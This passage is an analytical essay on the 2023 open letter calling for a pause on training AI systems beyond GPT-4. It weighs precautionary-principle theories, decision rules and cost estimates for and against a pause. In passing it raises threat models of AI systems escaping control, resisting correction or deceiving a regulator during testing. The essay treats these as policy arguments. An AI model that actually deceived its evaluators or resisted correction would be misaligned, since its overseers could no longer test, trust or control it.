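The pause also does not count as weak by Wiener and Rogers's two measures of degree, earliness and stringency. It takes effect before the models exist, and within its scope it is as stringent as a restriction can be. It is mild because it is short and affects few people, but their measures leave out duration and the number of people affected. "Moderate" is a fair description of the whole if it is understood as an average that includes some extremes.

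### The case for calling it strong

The opposite verdict is based on the words "only once", which imply that a laboratory without justified confidence in its system should not proceed even after six months.

Sachs (2011) gives the clearest test of strong precaution in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. Under this test, regulation applies by presumption when an activity poses a serious threat, even if the science is uncertain, and the activity's proponent has to overcome that presumption. The confidence clause meets both conditions, because training stays barred by default and the developer may not proceed if the evidence is inconclusive.

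Sachs contrasts this with the American law on toxic chemicals as it stood in 2011, before Congress amended it in 2016. The 1976 Act used the phrase "unreasonable risk" more than 35 times, and each time the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove such a risk. As a result, Sachs reports, the country lacked basic toxicity data for the great majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and other products. An AI developer in 2023 was in much the same position as a chemical company under that Act, and the confidence clause would have put it in the position of a drug company.

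This is strong precaution, but far from the most extreme kind. Sachs argues that the strong principle does not require eliminating all risk, and that a legislature could build in a cost-benefit test by making the proponent prove that the benefits outweigh the costs. The confidence clause resembles that arrangement, since it requires effects to be positive but risks only to be manageable. Stewart's prohibitory version, which requires proof of no appreciable risk, is stricter. Wingspread is also stricter in one way, because its conveners wanted proponents to show that no better alternative existed, while a laboratory under the letter would not have to show that anybody needed its model.

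The reasonable-doubt clause raises the standard again, but it stops short of Kaivanto's super-strong form, which tolerates no doubt. In his account, people applying the weak forms weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a technology against the harm of wrongly allowing it. Those applying the stronger forms treat some things, such as the survival of a species, as protected values that no gain can outweigh. Treating values this way violates decision theory's axiom of continuity, which implies that some chance of disaster is small enough to be worth taking for a sufficiently attractive gain, as when we accept a tiny chance of dying to drive to a restaurant.

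The confidence clause is consistent with the axiom. It requires more confidence as the potential effects grow, but it doesn't state that some effects can never be traded against benefits. In the expected-value formula for the standard of proof, the required probability of safety approaches 1 as the loss grows but stays below 1 for any finite loss. The clause can therefore rest on the same weighing of costs that Kaivanto finds in weak precaution. It is strong because the developer has to supply the evidence and training stops in the meantime.

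The undefined "we" weakens the case for reading the letter as strong precaution. If "we" includes the laboratories, the burden of proof is a formality. The strong reading needs an independent judge, and the closest the letter comes to one is the outside experts who would audit the protocols. The letter's objection to "unelected tech leaders" also supports this reading and echoes the Wingspread demand for a democratic process.

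The letter can also be read as falling between the two verdicts. Three weeks after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) described the pause as ending when the laboratories had adopted shared safety protocols. On that reading, the rule after the pause would resemble Stewart's best-available-technology version, because a laboratory could train any system as long as it used the approved safeguards. It would be stricter than Stewart's version because it would require outside audits and hold the safeguards to the reasonable-doubt standard. If the confidence clause then applied to each new system, the letter would call for a total ban, then compulsory safeguards, and finally something like licensing.

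Three of the eight features have the same mark on both readings: weak for the seriousness of the harm, strong for the evidence required and intermediate for compulsion. Scope moves by one step. The duration, default, burden of proof and standard of proof all change, three of them from one end of the scale to the other, and all four concern how a laboratory gets out of the pause. People who disagree about whether the letter is extreme may therefore agree about the dangers of AI and when to step in, and disagree only about what would have happened in September 2023.

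### A total halt and a duty to report

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an indefinite, worldwide halt is near the strong end of precaution, and its remedy goes further than the letter's in nearly every respect. Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, whereas FLI would have left existing systems running. His ceiling on training compute would have come down over the years as algorithms improved, so a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have been less likely to fall below it. He would have allowed no exceptions for governments or armies, and he was willing to see a rogue data centre destroyed by airstrike, a much harsher form of enforcement than the letter's "governments should step in".

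Even on the confidence reading, the letter differs greatly from Yudkowsky's halt. His halt would end when researchers had solved the alignment problem, so no laboratory could escape it by building one unusually safe system. The confidence clause applies to each system separately, so some could go ahead while others waited.

Yudkowsky's proposal is an odd example of precaution, though, because he was not very uncertain. He thought the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present conditions was the death of everyone on Earth. On Sandin's dimensions, the threat and the action are extreme but the uncertainty is small, and anyone who shares that belief needs no special principle to justify stopping. The open letter claimed much less about the danger, so it relied much more on precaution.

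A duty to report large training runs is near the weak end. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP to the government, along with how they protected the models and the results of their safety tests. Developers did not have to show that a model was safe, and the order gave officials no power to forbid a run, even if the report was alarming. In Stewart's terms, this is the most modest form of non-preclusion, since the government acted under uncertainty only to gather information.

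The reporting duty is not weak on every feature either. Like the letter, it applied to models because of their size, without any evidence that they were dangerous, so the two are equally strong on the evidence required to act. The duty was stronger on compulsion because it was binding from the start, while the letter began with a request. The duty also had no end date. Biden's order lasted almost 15 months before Trump revoked it, more than twice the length of the pause on its shortest reading.

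If the pause ends after six months, the letter is much closer to the reporting duty than to Yudkowsky's halt, since a laboratory would then have been free to train without even filing a report. If the confidence clause decides when training can resume, the letter is closer to Yudkowsky's halt, because it would have stopped a laboratory just as completely until the laboratory could justify its confidence in a system.

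## Whether the precautionary argument for the pause succeeds

A strict rule can rest on a good argument and a mild rule on a bad one, so the letter's place on the scale of precaution does not settle whether anyone should have accepted it. The drafters never set out their case step by step, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 may lead to catastrophic harm.
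2. Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control such systems.
3. A pause would reduce the chance of the harm.
4. A pause would cost little compared with the harm.
5. Therefore, the laboratories should pause.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) put the premises about danger and control into the letter's opening paragraph. The letter's only evidence that little would be lost by pausing is the promised "AI summer". The drafters gave no argument that a pause would reduce the danger, presumably because they thought it obvious, and critics have attacked this premise more than the others.

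### Whether the danger is plausible

The premise about catastrophe is only that the harm may happen, which is too easy to establish if any imaginable disaster counts. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that defenders of precaution therefore require the harm to be minimally plausible, a condition Henry Shue called an "anti-paranoia requirement".

Aaronson saw too many gaps in the story leading from the next training run to extinction, and found it just as easy to imagine GPT-5 saving the world from "various natural stupidities". A reader replied that a 50% chance of doom would be reason enough to stop. That is true, but it doesn't address Aaronson's point. If more capable systems prevent catastrophes as often as they cause them, the possibility of catastrophe is not a reason to train them or to stop.

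Laboratories have since trained many models more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the view that the next model would probably be fatal, but very weak evidence against a small risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 1% a year, there would be a 97% chance of getting through three years without one.

Aaronson also asked how signatories who had ridiculed GPT as a "stochastic parrot" could now call it dangerous. If GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid, he argued, GPT-5 should be safer, and laboratories should train it sooner. This objection weakens part of the letter's evidence, since the footnote on profound risks cites the paper that introduced the parrot phrase. A more accurate model would probably give bad medical advice less often. But the main risks the letter raises, such as mass unemployment and losing control of civilisation, grow as systems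 become more capable, so the argument for a pause should rest on those.

### Printing presses and other unpredictable inventions

Aaronson's first question to the signatories was whether their reasoning would have stopped "basically any nascent technology", such as printing, radio, aeroplanes or the Internet. Nobody could predict the effects of the printing press either. Aaronson challenged them to say openly that Europe should have paused its presses to avert the wars of religion, or that governments should have held back radio transmitters to prevent the rise of Hitler.

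This objection defeats any argument that relies on unpredictability alone. A cautious official in 1450 could have barred printers from working until everyone was confident that the effects of books would be positive, and no printer could have met that condition.

Aaronson himself noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky's camp would answer that AI differs from every earlier technology because it "could become to us as we are to orangutans". The letter supports a similar answer, because the drafters complained that nobody could predict or reliably control the systems. A printer could not foresee what his books would do to Europe, but he could stop his press. The damage came from people, whom other people could argue with, arrest or outlive. An AI system that resisted correction might leave no such chance to intervene. However, OpenAI could still switch GPT-4 off in March 2023, so the drafters had the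 least evidence for their claim about control, which is the one that separates AI from printing.

Another of Aaronson's readers suggested comparing AI with children engineered to surpass everyone else. The letter's footnote cites a precedent of this kind, human germline modification. Edited genes pass to later generations and an engineered virus spreads by itself, so both are more like an uncontrolled AI than a printing press is.

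Some people draw the opposite lesson from history and expect AI to turn out well because earlier inventions did. *We simply do not know*, an article on how regulators should decide when they lack probabilities, links this habit to John Maynard Keynes's list of ways people cope with an unknown future. One was to treat the present as a much better guide to the future than past experience justified. Keynes thought such techniques were "liable to collapse".

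The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument in the week the letter became public. He held that nobody could foresee where AI would lead, that extinction was only one of many remote possibilities, and that society should go ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that ignorance is not evidence of safety. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship approaching the Earth, he wrote, nobody would know what it was going to do, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Alexander was right, but by the same reasoning ignorance is not evidence of danger either, so supporters of a pause need a further principle for deciding what to do when they are ignorant.

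### When worst-case reasoning is justified

The best-known candidate is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why nobody should follow it in every case. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The political philosopher John Rawls accepted maximin only in special circumstances, and in 2006 Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle. In Gardiner's example, you choose between a gamble that gives you either $100 or a bullet and one that gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should take the second, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

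| Gardiner's condition | Whether the pause meets it |
|---|---|
| Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably | Largely. Informed people's estimates of catastrophe differed widely, and nobody could show which was right. |
| The chooser cares little for gains beyond what the precaution guarantees | Plausibly, if the pause is short. A patient waiting for a treatment that AI might find would disagree about a long one. |
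| The rejected option has unacceptable outcomes | Yes, if systems beyond GPT-4 could escape control. |
| The outcomes considered are realistic | Yes for some future system, but disputed for the one after GPT-4. |

So far the letter does fairly well, but Gardiner's principle also assumes that the precaution works. Steel includes this among the conditions in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describing a precaution that "assures that catastrophe will be avoided". A six-month pause would not assure that, because the laboratories may train the same dangerous system when it ends.

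As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the pause costs 1% of a year's world output and a catastrophe costs 50 years' output, or 5,000 times as much.

| | Training is dangerous, and a pause prevents the catastrophe | Training is dangerous, and a pause does not help | Training is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | −5,000 | −5,000 | 0 |
| Pause | −1 | −5,001 | −1 |

The worst result of training now is −5,000, and the worst result of pausing is −5,001, because the world could lose 1 by pausing and still suffer the catastrophe. Maximin, the rule that was supposed to justify strong precaution, therefore favors training.

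Another rule, minimax regret, does better. Regret is the difference between what you got and the best you could have got in the same circumstances, and the rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Training could lead to a regret of 4,999 units and pausing to a regret of at most 1, so the rule selects the pause.

Now suppose a pause might itself cause a catastrophe that steady progress would have avoided. If it did, training would yield 0 and pausing −5,001. The largest regret from pausing therefore rises to 5,001, and the rule narrowly favors training. Neither rule supports the pause if it could cause such a catastrophe.

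The rules fail because they ignore how likely each scenario is. *We simply do not know* suggests a looser method for regulators who have no probabilities, which is to ask how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's and how much they would lose by avoiding it. The article opposes unlimited spending on every conceivable catastrophe, since that would leave nothing for smaller but probable disasters. But it concludes that strong measures are reasonable against "unknown probabilities of genuine catastrophe" when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and it counts AI among the possible cases. A short pause could qualify if people had good reason to expect it to help.

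Philosophers also dispute whether Gardiner's conditions are the right test. Steel objects that they make the decision too easy, because almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that gives up little and is sure to prevent a catastrophe. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures what people regard as sensible precaution, and claims that navigators' varied practices capture it better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that the precautionary principle is better grounded in avoiding risk than in disliking unknown probabilities. If that is right, the letter's complaint that nobody can predict AI matters less than its drafters thought, and the possible size of the harm matters more.

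### How a pause might add to the danger

Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution is "literally paralyzing" because it forbids acting, refraining and everything in between. He points out that a nation that bans nuclear power as a precaution will probably burn more coal, which has its own dangers. Testing new medicines for longer protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from others. Regulations also cost money, which can harm health because poorer people tend to be less healthy. He thinks people overlook these effects because they focus on one danger at a time and feel losses more strongly than benefits they never receive.

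In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI among people who mostly agreed that it might destroy the world. Many of them had signed the letter, yet the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Most participants expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run, in which case the pause would have changed nothing. The participants instead took four main positions:

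- Some wanted a short pause, timed for the moment just before AI became dangerous and lasting no longer than the careful developers' lead.
- Others, including David Manheim, wanted to pause until governments had a regulator able to check advanced models for dangerous abilities.
- A third group wanted a total stop, because a sufficiently capable system might deceive the regulator or do harm while the regulator was testing it.
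- Opponents wanted no pause, and Nora Belrose argued that one would probably backfire.

The opponents' most specific argument was that a pause on training would not stop manufacturers from making better chips, so the laboratories could accumulate computing power and use it all at once when the pause ended. If the computing power available for the largest run quadrupled every year, it would double after six months and be 16 times as great after two years. Developers would then jump directly to the largest model, whose faults would be new to them, instead of passing through intermediate models and having the chance to find faults in each.

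This danger is small for a six-month pause and serious for one lasting several years. A credible long pause would reduce the stockpile somewhat, because companies buy fewer chips if they cannot use them to train larger models. But they could still use chips to serve customers, and computing capacity has grown enormously since 2023, so a lasting limit at GPT-4's level would have made a large jump possible when it ended.

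A pause that some companies ignored might also shift the lead to careless ones, because the most careful companies are the most likely to obey. Belrose expected some researchers to join laboratories in countries that had not paused, possibly working remotely, and others to train models illegally on hardware abroad. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause concerned only the largest training runs. That limit reduces the number of people affected, but the people it still covers are the most able to move.

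A pause might also harm safety research. Belrose thought work done before advanced models existed to experiment on had led researchers into dead ends. Some researchers replied that they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. If so, a six-month pause would have given them time without depriving them of anything, though a pause of several years might have left them studying obsolete systems.

Matthew Barnett argued that a temporary pause might become indefinite, as restrictions on genetic engineering and nuclear power had. He expected such a pause either to collapse, bringing the accumulated hardware into use all at once, or to require more and more international coercion. Supporters could point to treaties that had worked tolerably well, such as the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. Quintin Pope thought instead that AI's greatest danger was concentrated power, and that restrictions would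 help a few supposedly safe companies to hold it.

### The remedy has to pass its own test

Steel rejects two common answers to Sunstein. One is to ignore any danger whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold, but the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also meet that threshold. The other is to consider only the danger that prompted the decision. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection could then ignore the spread of resistant bacteria, and Steel sees no justification for that.

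Steel's own answer is to require consistency. A principle cannot justify a precaution that it would also forbid under the same standard of evidence. Among the precautions that pass this test, he prefers the less burdensome ones. The test does not paralyse regulators, because they can adjust the standard of evidence or choose a different precaution until the combination passes.

One precautionary principle is that people should stop any activity with a plausible path to catastrophe. If the letter's footnotes are right, this principle rules out training systems beyond GPT-4. But it also rules out a long pause that ends in a sudden jump to poorly understood systems, because nobody could control those systems either. The principle therefore cannot justify such a pause.

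Requiring stronger evidence of danger would not have saved the argument for the pause in 2023. A standard strict enough to exclude the danger of stockpiled hardware would probably also have excluded the danger that the next model would be catastrophic, since nobody had good evidence of that.

Changing the pause would have been a better remedy. The letter endorsed OpenAI's idea of limiting the growth of computing power, but it set no limit on how quickly training could grow after the halt. Such a limit would have prevented the laboratories from using their stockpiles all at once, which would have greatly weakened the main objection. The letter partly addressed the problem of careless rivals by asking for a verifiable pause that included all key actors. Such a pause might have been consistent in Steel's sense, but one that only the conscientious companies observed would not have been.

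According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall sets a further test, that a remedy should both protect people and produce evidence about the danger. The more evidence it is likely to produce, the less evidence is needed to justify starting it. The letter's safety protocols and outside audits would have produced some evidence, but a pause with an exception for controlled experiments, which the European Commission's guidelines allow, would have produced more.

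### What the numbers show

The cost of a pause is easier to estimate than its effect on the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs 1% of a year's world output, about $1 trillion, and that a catastrophe costs 50 years' output. If the pause reduces the probability of the catastrophe by *d*, it prevents an expected loss of 50*d* years' output. The pause is worthwhile if 50*d* is greater than 0.01, so *d* must exceed 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.98% would break even.

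Larger costs do not change the result much. If advanced AI would eventually raise world output by 20%, and the pause delays that gain by six months, the loss is about 10% of a year's output. To justify that loss, the pause has to cut the risk by 0.2 percentage points.

The same calculation can include Sunstein's point about poverty and health. He cites a careful American study which estimated that regulation causes one death for every $15 million it costs, although he does not endorse any particular figure. At that rate, a $1 trillion pause would cause about 67,000 deaths. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about eight billion people, so the pause would still save lives on average if it cut the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points.

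Advanced AI might also prevent other catastrophes. One participant in these arguments gave AI a 20% chance of destroying the world, but thought a century without it more likely than not to end in disaster or severe decline. A 50% chance over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.35 percentage points every six months. If advanced AI would remove that danger entirely, and if decline were as bad as a catastrophe, a six-month pause would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.37 points, instead of 0.02, to be justified. The 0.37 figure is probably far too high, because the same participant thought the other dangers would take generations to become critical.

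So far we have assumed that a pause can only help. Suppose instead that it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point if its supporters are right, and raises it by some amount if its opponents are right. The table shows how confident you would have to be that the supporters are right for the pause to be worthwhile.

| If the opponents are right, the pause raises the risk by | Confidence needed if it costs 1% of a year's output | Confidence needed if it costs 10% |
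|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2% | 20% |
| 0.5 points | 35% | 47% |
| 1 point | 51% | 60% |
| 2 points | 67% | 73% |

The possibility that a pause does as much harm as good raises the confidence needed to justify it from 2% to 51%. Making the pause ten times as expensive then raises that figure only to 60%. Cost therefore matters less, and the main dispute is over whether a pause lowers the risk at all. Manheim also concluded this from the 2023 debate, in which he came to think that the participants disagreed mostly about predictions and hardly at all about values.

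For the six-month pause of March 2023, both effects were probably small. The laboratories were not ready to begin their next large runs, and six months of extra hardware would not have caused much of a jump. But the pause needed to cut the risk by only 0.02 points to be worthwhile. A one-in-fifty chance of leading to rules that cut the risk by a full point would have been enough.

That argument is respectable, but it depends on the political effect that FLI hoped for. The letter attracted political attention even though no laboratory paused, so a defender has to show that an actual pause would have achieved more. It might have, because the companies would have had to negotiate under a real deadline. But the drafters did not make that case, and without it the premise that a pause reduces the danger is unsupported.

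### Mutual pauses and repairs

Since 2025, many advocates have called for a pause only once the United States and China have agreed on one that both can verify. This condition removes much of the worry that a pause would help careless rivals, and opening negotiations would not commit either country to pausing. The advocates add that China would have more reason to agree while it is behind in computing power than after catching up.

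Opponents of a pause argue that a country in the lead has reason to refuse one, and that the country behind could use the pause to build chip factories and resume with a much smaller disadvantage. A mutual pause that covers training but not chip production therefore recreates the problem of stockpiled hardware between countries.

Both governments might also sign a treaty and then cheat. Their military laboratories would continue in secret while independent safety researchers had access only to the last public models, so the gap between what AI could do and what anyone knew about controlling it might widen during the pause. Advocates reply that a treaty would slow AI even if governments cheated, because secret laboratories would lose the commercial investment and the millions of users that now help developers improve their systems. Both effects seem likely, and nobody has shown which would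 be larger.

OpenAI and Anthropic supplied a different kind of evidence when they delayed training in 2026 to strengthen their safeguards. A pause to make a list of specific repairs can reduce risk in an obvious way, even if outsiders cannot fully check the results. The 2023 letter asked the laboratories to use the pause to write protocols, but nobody then knew what the protocols would have to contain to make a more powerful system safe.
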